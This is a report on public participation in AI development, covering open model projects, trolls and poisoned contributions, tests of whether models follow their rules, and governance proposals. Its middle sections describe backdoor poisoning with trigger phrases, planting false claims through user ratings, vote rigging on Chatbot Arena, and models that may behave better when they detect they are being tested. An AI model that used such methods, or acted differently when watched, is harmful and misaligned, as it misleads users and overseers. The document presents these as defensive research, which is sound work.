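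The resulting models are strong for an open project. Marin says its 8-billion-weight model was the first open-source model of that size to outperform Llama 3.1 8B. Marin 32B was trained on about 6.4 trillion tokens and beat Google's Gemma 3 27B on 24 of 42 tests. By the rule used earlier for volunteer computing, its training took about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, two and a half times as many as Covenant-72B's.

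In 2026, the team trained a model with 129 billion weights that uses 16 billion of them for each token. Liang (2026) reports in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* that the team predicted a final loss of 2.252 before training and achieved a slightly lower one. Predictions like this could help a community decide whether a costly run is worth paying for.

Marin has done less work on the stages that turn a large base model into a chatbot. When Feng and colleagues made their comparisons, it had released Marin 32B only as a base model. Marin's *About Delphi* describes a 25-billion-weight model from 2026 that was trained on mostly English text and has had no instruction or safety training. Contributors have therefore had more opportunity to influence how these larger models learn than how they respond to users.

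### OLMo and publication without shared decisions

The Allen Institute for AI releases the weights, training data and code of its OLMo models, along with detailed reports, but its own researchers and their partners choose what to train. The latest generation is the Olmo 3 family described earlier. *OLMoE* (2024), a report on an earlier model in the series, thanks "teammates" at the institute, the company Contextual AI and the University of Washington. An outsider who dislikes a decision can usually build a different version but has no regular way to change the official one.

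Full publication is still very useful to outside researchers, who can change one ingredient and measure its effect, or reuse published work, as FlexOlmo does with the OLMo 2 architecture. Marin goes further by inviting proposals before decisions are final. But in both cases people need computing power to act on what they learn, and an ordinary reader can do little with several terabytes of training data.

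### What people without technical training can do

Most of these routes are open to anyone in principle but require considerable skill:

| Route | What it takes | Usable without machine-learning training? |
|---|---|---|
| Offering a model to a combined system | A fine-tuned model and a short form | Only with help from someone who can train it |
| Training a FlexOlmo component | A very large body of text, a computing cluster and engineers | No |
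| Proposing a Marin experiment | Working code and a good understanding of how language models are built | Rarely |
| Entering Marin's speedrun | A more efficient way to train a model, with code and machines to test it | No, though students can learn |
| Using Marin's Datashop | A dataset to upload, or a written prompt | Yes |

The speedrun is a competition to train better models with less computation. In *Project1*, a university assignment based on it, students form groups of two to four, set up their own machines and software, and submit one successful run before trying to improve on it. This is a reasonable introduction for a computing student, but a nurse who wants a chatbot to explain medicines more clearly would have to do a lot of technical work first.

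She could more easily use the Datashop, where Marin invites people to upload a dataset or write a prompt to help create one. The team still has to test and select the data, so her contribution might not end up in a model. Writing principles for an open-weight model, as in Community Models, is even simpler.

Feng and colleagues suggest building tools that turn plain-language feedback into a specialised model, so people could contribute without learning to train one. For now, the nurse's best option is probably to work with an engineer. Her association could write the examples and judge the answers while the engineer handles the training, and they could agree beforehand on who may approve changes or withdraw the model.

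## Trolls, false identities and poisoned contributions

A nurses' association that trains its own model knows who its members are. A project open to everyone does not, so some of its contributors may be trying to mislead it. Their attacks take several forms, which need different defences:

| Threat | Who is behind it | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive users | Individuals acting alone | Insult the chatbot or give false ratings, often for fun |
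| Coordinated groups | Many real people with a shared plan | Push the same opinion or rating together |
| Sybil attacks | One party posing as many people | Cast extra votes or enter a lottery many times |
| Data poisoning | Anyone who can get text or ratings into the training data | Plant material meant to change the model |

One attack can combine several of these, as when someone uses a thousand false accounts to submit poisoned ratings. Coordinated groups are the hardest to judge, because a community campaigning for its own language can look much like an organised attack.

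### Tay and BlenderBot 3

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot aimed at 18- to 24-year-olds, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. It soon posted racist messages and denied the Holocaust, and Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours. The BBC's *Tay*, a news report from that week, quotes the company's head of research, Peter Lee, who apologised and blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people". According to PCWorld, Lee did not explain how the attack worked, but many believed that users had asked Tay to repeat their phrases, which it then added to its vocabulary. Some of its worst messages may therefore have been repeated from users rather than learned.

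Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States in August 2022. Meta collected conversations and ratings first and trained on them later, which left time to check them. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months and reported that about 30% of participants sent toxic messages or tried to provoke the chatbot. This figure is rough because they called a conversation adversarial if a safety program flagged more than 5% of its messages, so two flagged messages were enough in a conversation of average length.

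Users' ratings were not very reliable either. Paid judges assessed samples of the chatbot's answers, with three judges per answer. They rated 90% of the answers users had liked as good, compared with 82.5% of the answers nobody had rated, so a thumbs-up added little information. They also approved of 46% of the answers users had marked as inappropriate. Some of those users were probably trolling, while others may have had stricter standards than the judges.

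Meta trained a new version, BlenderBot 3x, on the judges' assessments and the users' ratings. Evaluators considered 94.4% of its responses good, compared with 85.3% for the original. Input from a public that includes many trolls can therefore improve a chatbot, though here paid judges helped decide which users to believe.

### Judging users as well as their messages

Software can make some of these decisions. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained small models to tell safe messages from unsafe ones. The training data had 200 labelled messages from simulated users, about ten from each. Half the users were helpers, who always gave the right label. The rest were trolls, who gave the wrong label 80% of the time in the main test.

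The method that worked best in that test has three steps:

1. The software divides the data into parts and predicts the labels in each part, using a model trained on the other parts.
2. It compares each user's labels with the predictions. If a user disagrees too often, it discards everything from that user.
3. For the remaining users, it discards only the labels that disagree with the predictions.

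The researchers also tried trolls who submitted only cleverly disguised abuse and always labelled it safe. The table shows how often the finished models misjudged new messages:

| Method | Trolls who usually give the wrong label | Trolls who label disguised abuse as safe |
|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 31% | 21% |
| Judging each label separately | 19% | 31% |
| Judging users and their labels | 12% | 28% |
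| Removing all troll data, which is possible only in a simulation | 8% | 5% |

Judging users works because trolls tend to misbehave repeatedly. But none of the methods improved on unfiltered training when trolls disguised their abuse, probably partly because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of it.

A gentler version gives each label a trust score:

trust = α × (how well this label fits the prediction) + (1 − α) × (average fit of the user's other labels)

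When α is 0.5, a label with a fit of 0.6 from a user whose other labels average 0.2 scores 0.4. The software discards labels that score below a chosen threshold. On 527 real messages from BlenderBot 3 conversations, a similar score identified bad messages better than judging each message separately. In *BlenderBot 3* (2022), Meta said it planned to use such methods to filter its training data.

### The 250-document study

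A poisoner doesn't need an account if the developer collects text from the public web. Poisoners may aim to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. Standard tests can miss it because they are unlikely to include the phrase. Earlier research assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which becomes less practical as datasets grow.

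Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text of each. The documents were meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger.

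The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in two other tests. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests only when they contained the trigger. The number of poisoned examples remained the main factor even when the researchers raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

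The main result covers only gibberish output, which can disrupt a service but doesn't spread an opinion or give an attacker control. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive realistic post-training, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. Their largest pretraining run used 260 billion tokens, about a twentieth of Olmo 3's 5.5 trillion.

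Poisoners may still have an advantage over honest volunteers. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. OpenAI's mid-training test used roughly 800 times as much text about well-behaved AI, with little consistent effect on general behaviour. The experiments are too different for a direct comparison, but a rare trigger is probably easier to teach because nothing else in the data contradicts it, whereas a volunteer's story about an honest assistant can be outweighed by all the other text about AI.

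### Poisoned ratings and rigged votes

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes how a user could plant a false claim in a model by rating its answers, even though rating seems safer than writing because users can only approve or reject what the model has written. The user prompts the model so that it sometimes makes the claim, then approves the answers that contain it. If the developer later trains on these ratings, the model may repeat the claim to other people.

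The researchers first measured how much harm such training could do by putting false answers directly into the data, which an ordinary user could not do. They trained a model with 7 billion weights on 2,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned. The model then chose the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93% of open questions. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%, so that test would not have revealed the problem.

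Hillel and colleagues report that the attack also works with an ordinary user's access, and that hundreds of interactions can be enough. They used it to plant false financial news and to make a model write insecure code. But one poisoned rating in ten is far more than a single user could supply to a popular chatbot. Some of the false claims were about invented creatures, so the model had no prior knowledge that contradicted them. It is unclear how well the attack would work against a developer that filters its ratings.

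Public votes on models have a similar weakness. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) used about 1.7 million past votes from Chatbot Arena to simulate dishonest voting without affecting the real rankings. The models are anonymous, and each appears in only about 1% of comparisons, so an attacker who votes only when the target model appears may need more than 10,000 interactions to raise it by one place.

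An attacker can do much better by using every vote. Chatbot Arena calculates its rankings with the Bradley–Terry formula, which links the scores of all the models, so a vote between two models can change a third model's rank. In the simulation, attackers who could guess which models they were comparing improved a model's ranking with only hundreds of votes. Since reward models often use the same formula, an attacker might be able to change an answer's score by rating other answers, which would be harder to notice.

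### Simulating attacks on a living constitution

To test how well their living constitution process would resist bad actors, Beltoft and colleagues simulated 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50. Developers held half of the committee's seats, and the simulation assumed that all of them were honest. A lottery among the citizens filled the other half once, and the members then stayed for all 100 rounds. Each round went like this:

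1. Twenty citizens proposed a provision. Every provision was either harmful or harmless, but nobody in the simulation could see which. Honest citizens proposed harmful ones by mistake 5% of the time.
2. Fifty citizens reviewed existing provisions and could claim that people genuinely disagreed about one. If the committee accepted the claim, it marked the provision as contested.
3. The committee dealt with up to 20 proposals and claims in order of arrival. Honest members recognised whether a proposal was harmful 85% of the time. Bad members voted for harmful proposals and against harmless ones 95% of the time. A proposal needed 25 votes.
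4. A fifth of newly settled provisions became permanent, and nobody could contest them again.

The researchers tried three attack strategies with different shares of bad citizens, running each combination 30 times. A run passed if no more than 10% of the provisions in the final document were harmful. The threshold is the largest share of bad citizens at which at least 95% of runs passed:

| Strategy | What bad citizens did | Threshold |
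|---|---|---|
| Capture | Proposed harmful provisions 90% of the time but reviewed honestly | 55% |
| Mixed | Half used capture and half used dilution | 65% |
| Dilution | Proposed harmless provisions 95% of the time but disputed everything they reviewed | 80% |

A short calculation shows roughly how many bad members it takes to control the committee. If it has *b* bad members, the expected number of votes for a harmful proposal is:

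0.15 × (50 − *b*) + 0.95 × *b* = 7.5 + 0.8*b*

This reaches 25 when *b* is about 22. Bad members don't need a majority, because honest members sometimes vote for a harmful proposal by mistake. Those 22 would be 88% of the citizens on the committee if developers hold half the seats, but only 44% if developers hold none.

The simulated thresholds are lower than 88% mainly because of chance. Suppose 60% of citizens are bad and use capture. They would win 15 seats on average in the lottery, and a harmful proposal would get 19.5 votes on average. But in about one lottery in seven, they would win 18 seats or more. With 18 seats, the average rises to 21.9 votes, and about one harmful proposal in eight would reach 25 by chance. Since 56% of all proposals would be harmful, harmful ones would make up about 14% of those accepted, above the 10% limit. In the published results, more than a quarter of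 runs failed at this level, although the median document was only 2% harmful.

Dilution mostly causes delay. Averaged over all shares of bad citizens, 2,737 items were still waiting at the end, compared with 444 under capture. Only 40% of harmless proposals entered the document, compared with 67% under capture. The document can also become more harmful, because diluters on the committee vote against harmless proposals. When every citizen was a diluter, the median document was 23% harmful, although only 5% of proposals were harmful.

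A backlog formed even with no bad citizens. The 20 new proposals in each round used all of the committee's capacity, so any claim of disagreement made the queue longer. After 100 rounds, an average of 465 items were still waiting, and 23% of harmless proposals had not entered the document. A real committee would therefore need more time, or several panels working at once, even without hostile behaviour. The 80% threshold for dilution applies only to a committee with this capacity.

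The simulation leaves out several of the dangers described earlier. Its bad citizens act independently, so they cannot organise a campaign or time their claims to overwhelm the committee. Participants cannot create false accounts and do not try to persuade each other. The results are useful for comparing designs, but they cannot show how many attackers a real process would withstand.

### Defences and their cost to openness

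Moderators can read a small dataset in full. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 1,600 hours to read OpenAssistant's messages, assuming the earlier estimate of 32 million tokens. Reading Olmo 3's pretraining text would take more than 30,000 years without a break, so developers have to rely on software filters. These filters probably catch gibberish more easily than well-written falsehoods. Moderation also gives moderators power over honest contributors. Moderators of the project that collected principles from Americans kept only about a quarter of the statements.

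Identity checks are the most direct defence against Sybil attacks. Without them, someone could add 1,222 false accounts to a population of 1,000 honest people and control 55% of the names in a lottery, the highest captured share that the simulated committee could tolerate. Chatbot Arena looks for bots and unusual voting patterns, and Min and colleagues suggest that daily limits for each internet address could stop the slower kind of vote rigging. These limits are easy to apply, but they may block people who share a connection in a library or hostel, and an attacker can evade them by using many connections.

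Official documents are harder to fake, but requiring them excludes people who have none and may discourage those who fear being identified. Identity checks also do not stop a real person from lying. Allen and colleagues describe the same limit for website data, where trusted computing systems can confirm which site the data came from but not that it is correct.

**Sortition** limits the influence of a small but active group. Suppose 100 of 1,000 citizens belong to an organised group. If all of them attend an open meeting and only 50 other people come, the group has two thirds of the votes. A lottery for 50 seats among all 1,000 citizens would give the group about five seats, if everyone is equally willing to serve. But most people then have no vote, and an unlucky draw can still favour the group. Regular lotteries would limit how long a bad result lasts, although each new committee would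 need time to learn the work.

**Reputation weights**, such as the trust scores that Ju and colleagues tested, let anyone contribute but give some people less influence. They suit questions with a right answer, such as whether a message is abusive. They are much riskier for questions about values, because people in a minority may lose influence for disagreeing with the majority in good faith. Filtering also removes useful data. In the main test, only 54% of the examples that the best method discarded came from the troll data it was meant to remove. New contributors have no record, so a system that trusts only established users would favour those who joined first.

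Projects that pool computing power defend themselves similarly, using programs that check contributors' updates. These programs can measure whether an update improves predictions, but there is no comparable test of whether a moral judgment is right.

**Reserved seats** had the clearest effect in the simulation. When at least 75% of citizens were bad and used the mixed strategy, the median harmless share of the document depended heavily on how many seats developers held:

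| Seats held by developers | Median share of harmless provisions |
|---|---|
| 0% or 25% | 0% |
| 50% | 58% |
| 75% or 100% | 100% |

The safest arrangements leave citizens with a quarter of the seats or none, so they could no longer outvote the developers. On Arnstein's ladder, this would be closer to placation than partnership. Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge that this protection reduces citizens' power.

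The protection also depends entirely on developers being honest. If the 25 developers on an evenly split committee behaved like the simulation's bad citizens, a harmful proposal would get 27.5 votes on average even if every citizen member was honest. Requiring two thirds of the votes would raise the number of bad members needed to pass a harmful proposal from about 22 to 33. But only 11 bad members could then block most harmless proposals, compared with 22 under the original rule. Another option is to divide the reserved seats among independent bodies, such as universities, patients' associations and an ombudsman, so that none holds enough seats to pass or block a proposal alone.

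## From public input to a working model: testing, authority and cost

Public participation produces only a document or a set of ratings, even if the process keeps out every troll. Someone still has to check that the finished model follows the public's input, the developer has to accept that input, and someone has to pay for the work.

### Testing whether a model follows the public's wishes

Someone has to turn a public wish into a rule, and training then has to turn that rule into model behaviour. Each of the two main company studies left one of these steps unchecked. Huang and colleagues say that none of their tests directly assessed whether the model followed the principles drawn from public input. OpenAI never showed participants the final rules it had drawn from their rankings. It accepts that the only way to be sure the rules reflected their views would have been to ask them about each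 proposed change and its effects on the model.

Huang and colleagues asked both of their models about some of the public's principles. When asked about avoiding claims without good evidence, the public model agreed that accuracy should be a high priority, while the other model replied that it had no principles in that sense. This suggests that training had some effect, but a model can endorse a principle in one answer and break it in the next. In early 2025, *C3AI* noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained with Constitutional AI follows a specific principle.

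Researchers have since built several tests, mostly for companies' documents. They divide a document into separate rules, write situations that test each one, and ask a language model to grade the answers. *SpecEval* used 20 prompts for each rule. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's version, which mostly uses short, everyday requests. In one, a developer has told the chatbot to always reply with a single haiku, and it passes only if it still does so when a user asks for three. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* reports a harsher audit, in which an AI agent holds long conversations designed to make the model break a rule.

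| Test | Rules tested | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| *SpecEval* | 118 rules from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Judged by their own company's models, Anthropic's models followed its rules 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64% |
| Model Spec Evals | 225 points in OpenAI's Model Spec | Compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* | 205 rules from Anthropic and 197 from OpenAI | Violations fell from 15.0% to 2.0% between Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.6, and from 11.7% to 3.6% between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 |

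Both later tests measured GPT-4o against the Model Spec, though perhaps not the same edition of it. GPT-4o failed 28% of OpenAI's simple prompts but had a violation rate of only 11.7% in the audit, which was designed to provoke failures. The two tests probably define failure differently. OpenAI's grader scores each answer from 1 to 7 and fails anything below 6, while the audit counted a suspected violation only after checking it against the document. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they are not weighted by a rule's importance or how often it matters in real use.

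The graders are another weakness. One OpenAI rule on preventing imminent harm tells the model to give disclaimers and only generic advice. In *SpecEval*, the AI judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, although CPR was what was needed. *SpecEval* attributes this to both the wording of the rule and the judges' literal reading of it. A one-sentence principle from a member of the public would probably leave even more room for such mistakes. A company's grader may also favour that company's models. OpenAI used GPT-5 Thinking as the grader, and the same model got the highest score.

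Google's low score in *SpecEval* may mean very little. The rules came from Sparrow, an experimental chatbot from 2022, and Chan says in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that it is unclear whether they still apply to Google's models.

Sana and colleagues came closer to testing public principles by having GPT-5.2 rank five models' answers against the constitution from the American public. Five methods of combining the rankings put the models in the same order. But one answer always ranks first, even when every answer breaks the principle, so a ranking cannot show that any model did what the public asked.

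The falling violation rates are encouraging, but the audit could not determine their cause. Companies may have trained models more closely on their own documents, improved the models in general, or produced models that detect when they are being tested and behave better then.

The people who wrote the principles could judge the answers themselves. With 50 principles, 20 situations for each and five people per answer, they would make 5,000 judgments. If each judgment took three minutes and participants earned $15.50 an hour, the minimum Huang and colleagues paid their raters, this would cost just under $4,000. Participants would need help designing the situations. In OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*, the founders of the Collective Intelligence Project argue that the public's worries should guide evaluations but that experts know what is practical to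 test.

Chan, a researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, wants developers to publish test results for every behaviour in their documents, along with any serious violations that occur after release. Otherwise, a developer could change its document in response to the public but leave the model as it was. Chan acknowledges that a company under pressure to report high scores might make its rules vaguer or leave out the difficult ones, which may be the ones the public cares about most.

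### How deep post-training reaches

A model can pass a test of its answers while keeping tendencies from pretraining. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, looked for these in two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. One was the base model. The other, called Instruct, had also gone through post-training, including direct preference optimisation. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers, and Tam examined the numbers in the eighteenth of 32 layers:

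1. Tam started with a scale from earlier research, which had used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find the pattern of numbers that best separates Republican from Democratic text in the Instruct model. Given one tweet from each party, the scale puts them in the right order about 93.5% of the time.
2. Both models completed 84 openings on political and other subjects. The base model's scores covered a range of 1.75 points and the Instruct model's only 0.40. The base model called Medicare for All "a disaster for the American people" but described abortion access as "a right, not a privilege". The Instruct model gave neutral descriptions or listed arguments on both sides.
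3. Software separated the numbers into 32,768 features, each of which responds to a particular kind of text. Tam identified five with clear partisan content. These were sometimes active in the base model but never in the Instruct model.
4. Tam artificially strengthened individual features while the models wrote. With a feature for attacks on President Biden turned up, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the Instruct model still described them neutrally.

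Tam concludes that post-training left the partisan structure in place but disconnected it from what the model writes. The structure is not itself a fault, since a model has to recognise partisan language to describe both sides fairly. But the model's neutrality may be fragile. In earlier research, strengthening the whole partisan pattern instead of a single feature made the Instruct model reverse its positions and invent political authorities. Tam suggests that a long conversation where users reveal their politics could have a similar effect, but did not test this.

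The evidence comes from one small model released in 2024. The scale was fitted to the Instruct model, so the base model's scores are not a reliable measure of left or right. Tam chose the five partisan features by reading the tweets that activated them most, and used only 12 openings to test the effect of strengthening features. Llama 3.1's post-training used no reinforcement learning, so models trained with RLHF or Constitutional AI may differ.

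A community that trains an open-weight model to be neutral would be wise to test it in long conversations as well as on single questions. Further fine-tuning might also weaken the neutrality, so the community should repeat the tests after each change.

### Tracing an answer to a contribution

Contributors may also want to know which answers their text affected. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches the training text of the institute's models for passages that match an answer word for word. It can show a volunteer that a phrase in an answer also appears in her story, but not that the model would have answered differently without the story, because the same phrase may appear in many other documents. The tool helps little with ratings and principles, which can change an answer without supplying any of its words. It also requires access to the training text, which most companies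 keep private.

Influence functions address cause more directly by estimating how the probability of an answer would change if one training example counted for more or less. These estimates are approximate and take a lot of computing for a large model. A story that slightly changes thousands of answers may also have too little effect on any one of them to stand out.

The most direct way to measure a contribution's effect is to train the model with and without it and compare the results. Doing this for each volunteer's pretraining text would be far too expensive, but a project could do it for a group of principles in a short post-training stage. It could also train each version several times to separate the effect of the principles from chance. Contributors would then learn their combined effect, but not the effect of each person's contribution.

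### Who could refuse public input

Good tests would show whether a developer had followed the public's wishes, but would not oblige it to do so. In the main prototypes, organisers could always refuse a contribution:

| Project | Who could refuse | What contributors could do next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | Volunteer reviewers and moderators, then the engineers who chose the training data | Train another model on the open dataset |
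| Constitution from the American public | The researchers, and Anthropic for its commercial models | Reuse the published statements and votes |
| OpenAI's collective alignment study | The company's researchers and internal reviewers | Reuse the published rankings |
| Apertus charter | The Apertus team | Train the open weights on a different charter |
| Marin | The project's maintainers | Run the experiment elsewhere |
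| The system built from researchers' models | The organisers | Withdraw their model |

Contributors could usually take their work elsewhere, but none of these projects gave them a vote that could overturn a refusal.

OpenAI's usual process for revising the Model Spec also keeps the final decision inside the company. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) states that any employee can propose a change and that staff from several departments approve the final text. OpenAI says that many changes have come from public feedback, but users cannot require it to adopt a change.

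US government agencies also have the final say on new regulations, but they have to consider public comments and respond to the significant ones. *DOCKET* (2026) links 42.3 million comments to 17,198 proposed rules. When agencies rewrote a provision, they adopted wording from the comments 11% to 26% of the time. This range covers only provisions that the agencies rewrote, so it is not directly comparable with the single principle that Anthropic took from its experiment. But it shows that public comments can have a visible effect even when officials keep a veto. AI developers could accept the same duty to respond and still keep their veto.

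### Criticism of participation without power

Critics argue that consultation can make a developer look accountable without making it accountable. Peter and Devlin cite a 2022 warning by Sloane and colleagues about "participation-washing", where apparent inclusion hides cheap or unpaid work and gives communities no real influence. A volunteer who writes training conversations could be in this position if a company uses the conversations but gives her no other influence.

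Birhane and colleagues (2022) treat participation as a way to shift power from designers to the people a system affects. By this standard, a large and varied group of raters is not enough if the developer alone decides what to ask them and how to use their answers. Peter and Devlin place all the studies they reviewed at the consultative end of Delgado and colleagues' scale of participation.

In 2024, Suresh and colleagues argued that participation in foundation models, general-purpose models that companies adapt to many products, needs a specific setting. When people are asked how a chatbot should behave in general, they have to imagine everything from homework to medical advice. If patients are instead asked how it should explain a new prescription, they can draw on their own experience and are more likely to notice when an answer leaves out something important.

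*Going public* (Groves 2023) reports a similar difficulty inside companies, based on interviews with outside experts and people who worked on participation in the AI industry. The interviewees mentioned 19 methods and mostly supported participation, but the researchers found that companies did hardly any of it. Staff blamed fixed deadlines, small budgets and poor coordination between teams. Many also asked how the public could assess a model such as GPT-4, which has so many possible uses.

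These interviews are more than three years old, and some people refused to take part or were reluctant to share details that might identify them. Groves expected companies to prefer quick and cheap methods that collect individual opinions, such as online polls. OpenAI's 2025 study largely fits this prediction, although participants also explained their choices in writing.

### The case for expert review

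Developers have good reasons to keep some control. A model must obey the law, and a rule that seems harmless in one conversation may be dangerous when millions of people use the model. OpenAI refused to allow more tailored political content for that reason. Its reviewers also considered whether the model could reliably tell what a user intended.

Expertise does not settle disagreements about values, however. OpenAI says that advanced models still need a Model Spec because greater intelligence does not determine which ethical trade-offs a model should make. Likewise, an engineer at the company can estimate how often a model will misread a user's intentions, but has no special authority to decide how many errors are acceptable in return for more freedom.

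The Model Spec already separates hard rules from defaults, and this distinction could help divide decisions between a company and the public. Hard rules prevent serious harm, and neither users nor the businesses that build on OpenAI's models can override them. Defaults cover matters such as tone and how to treat disputed subjects, and users can change them. A company could keep its veto over the hard rules and let a public body decide the defaults. Some defaults also raise safety questions, so an independent panel would have to settle disputes about which group a rule belongs to. OpenAI has not offered this arrangement.

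### Proposals for binding power

*Democratic AI is Possible* sets out the Democracy Levels framework, which describes steps by which an AI company could hand over decisions to the public. At the lower levels, a public process informs the company's decision, while at the higher levels the public's decision binds the company. A company could start with one subject, such as political content, and add others if the process works. Outsiders can use the framework to judge a company's claims, but it cannot force the company to move up a level.

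Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes using the US government's buying power. A council of 100 randomly chosen, representative citizens would select three constitutions, and a company could win the relevant federal contracts only if its model followed one of them:

1. AI companies, universities and non-profits submit constitutions. Members of the public can also submit one if they collect 100,000 electronic signatures.
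2. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government office, checks the submissions for missing parts and serious risks.
3. Council members spend three months learning about AI, then begin a two-year term.
4. They choose three constitutions, which normally stay in force for two years.
5. The government office evaluates models trained on each constitution. It can recall the council and suggest amendments if the technology changes too much.

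Companies could still sell models trained on other constitutions if they gave up these contracts. Frazier expects few to do so, and thinks large private customers would come to prefer the approved models too. The federal government already sets similar conditions. According to Chan, an executive order requires the language models the government buys to be truthful and open about ideological judgments.

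The council would have more power than the participants in any of the prototypes, but several parts of the plan could limit that power:

- **Drafting.** The council would choose from finished documents, many of them written by the companies it is supposed to influence. Collecting 100,000 signatures would be much easier for a large organisation than for a small community.
- **Information.** Experts from government and industry would prepare the training materials. The council would probably also need advisers of its own to question them.
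- **Minorities.** Choosing three constitutions leaves room for disagreement, but Frazier does not specify a voting method. If the same majority could choose all three, minorities might be no better off than with one.
- **Reach.** A company could give the government a compliant model and sell a different one to everyone else. People outside the United States would have no seats on the council, although many of them use the same models.
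- **Politics.** A government could use its control over testing and contracts to push for a constitution that suited it.

The plan also depends on reliable tests. GPT-4o failed 28% of one test and had a violation rate of 11.7% in another, so a company that lost a contract would dispute the method. The government would have to set a pass mark in advance, and the council would need some control over it. Otherwise, officials could approve a constitution's wording and then accept a model that often violated it. Frazier presents the council as a sketch that may contain fatal flaws.

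### What each part would cost

Public input is cheap compared with training a large model from scratch. The following figures use the earlier price of $2 per GPU-hour and leave out engineers' salaries and most failed experiments:

| Item | Approximate cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Paying 1,500 people to rate answers | £16,000 | PRISM |
| Running a pilot public process | $100,000 | Each of OpenAI's ten grants in 2023 |
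| Training a small model on a charter | $500 | The small Apertus 1.5 model |
| Three more weeks of reinforcement learning | $225,000 | Olmo 3.1 Think |
| Training a 32-billion-weight model from the start | $2.75 million | Olmo 3 |
| Running one machine with eight GPUs for a year | $140,000 | 8 × 24 hours × 365 days × $2 |

A pilot process would therefore cost about 200 times as much as the computing needed to apply its results to a small model. Most of the money would go to recruiting people, giving them time to learn and interpreting what they say. Training a model with as much computation as Grok 4 would cost about $1.3 billion at Olmo 3's price per operation, so even an expensive public process would be a small part of that budget.

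A permanent body would cost much more than a pilot. If Frazier's 100 council members worked full-time for an illustrative salary of $60,000 a year, their pay for the briefing and the two-year term would total $13.5 million. This is nearly five times the cost of the Olmo 3 run, and it excludes staff and advisers. A patients' association could not afford that, though the US government easily could.

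Running the model is a continuing expense that volunteers rarely cover. One machine with eight GPUs might be enough for a small community, but a national service would need many more, along with staff to fix faults and deal with abuse. Without this funding, a community could influence a model and then be unable to use it.

Simulated participants would cost less than real ones, but they can leave out the views of the people a consultation is meant to reach. In *DOCKET*, language models wrote convincing comments on proposed US regulations, but mostly made the same points as government bodies and businesses. They rarely raised the points that labour unions, campaigners or individuals had made, even when prompted to write as one of them.

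### Slow consultations and fast releases

Between February 2024 and June 2026, the median model that led Epoch AI's capabilities index stayed in first place for only seven weeks. The briefing for Frazier's council would take almost twice that long, and the council's two-year term would span about 15 seven-week periods. Even collecting ready-made models from researchers took Feng and colleagues about four months.

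Companies also plan their rules over short periods. OpenAI says it usually writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead. Participants in a six-month consultation could therefore discuss rules the company has already replaced, or miss a new model ability introduced halfway through.

This matters less for general principles, which most of PRISM's returning participants still held after two years. Developers can train each new model on the same written requirement to admit uncertainty, for example. New uses, such as letting a chatbot send emails or spend money, are more difficult because the earlier participants may have had no opinion on them.

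A standing panel could revise the main principles once a year and meet at short notice when a developer adds an important ability. Before each release, the developer would run the agreed tests and give the panel the answers that had changed most. The panel could review them in a week or two if it had already agreed on the tests. It would still need the power to delay a release, because otherwise a developer could publish the model before the panel had finished.

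### Open-weight models as a starting point

A community can gain this power without waiting for a leading company to grant it. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind closed ones. If this gap stays the same, a group that starts a six-month consultation today could end it with access to an open-weight model better than today's best closed model. The group could then pay only for post-training and running the model, and it would choose its own release date.

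However, the group would have no influence over the earlier stages, because the original developer has already chosen the pretraining text, the languages and the way the model divides words into tokens. A community whose language is rare in that text may get a fluent statement of its principles in English but poor answers in its own language. Fine-tuning can improve these answers, but it cannot easily supply everything pretraining left out. If Tam's findings hold more widely, the model may also keep political associations that its new principles only partly control.

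The developer also decides whether to publish the weights of its next model. If it doesn't, the community can keep using its current version, which will gradually fall behind newer models. If it publishes them, the community has to repeat its training and tests to switch to the new model. It can easily reuse its charter and training examples, but usually not changes made directly to the old weights. Communities that expect to switch models should therefore put most of their effort into text, ratings and tests.

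### Public institutions as hosts

Publicly funded models could also open the earlier stages to participation. The Apertus team, for example, controls everything from the choice of pretraining text to the final release. The federal technology universities in Zurich and Lausanne lead the project, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre provides the computing power. Much of the money comes from the Swiss government through the ETH Board, which the government appoints to oversee the universities. Anyone can run the published weights, and the telecommunications company Swisscom offers the model to businesses.

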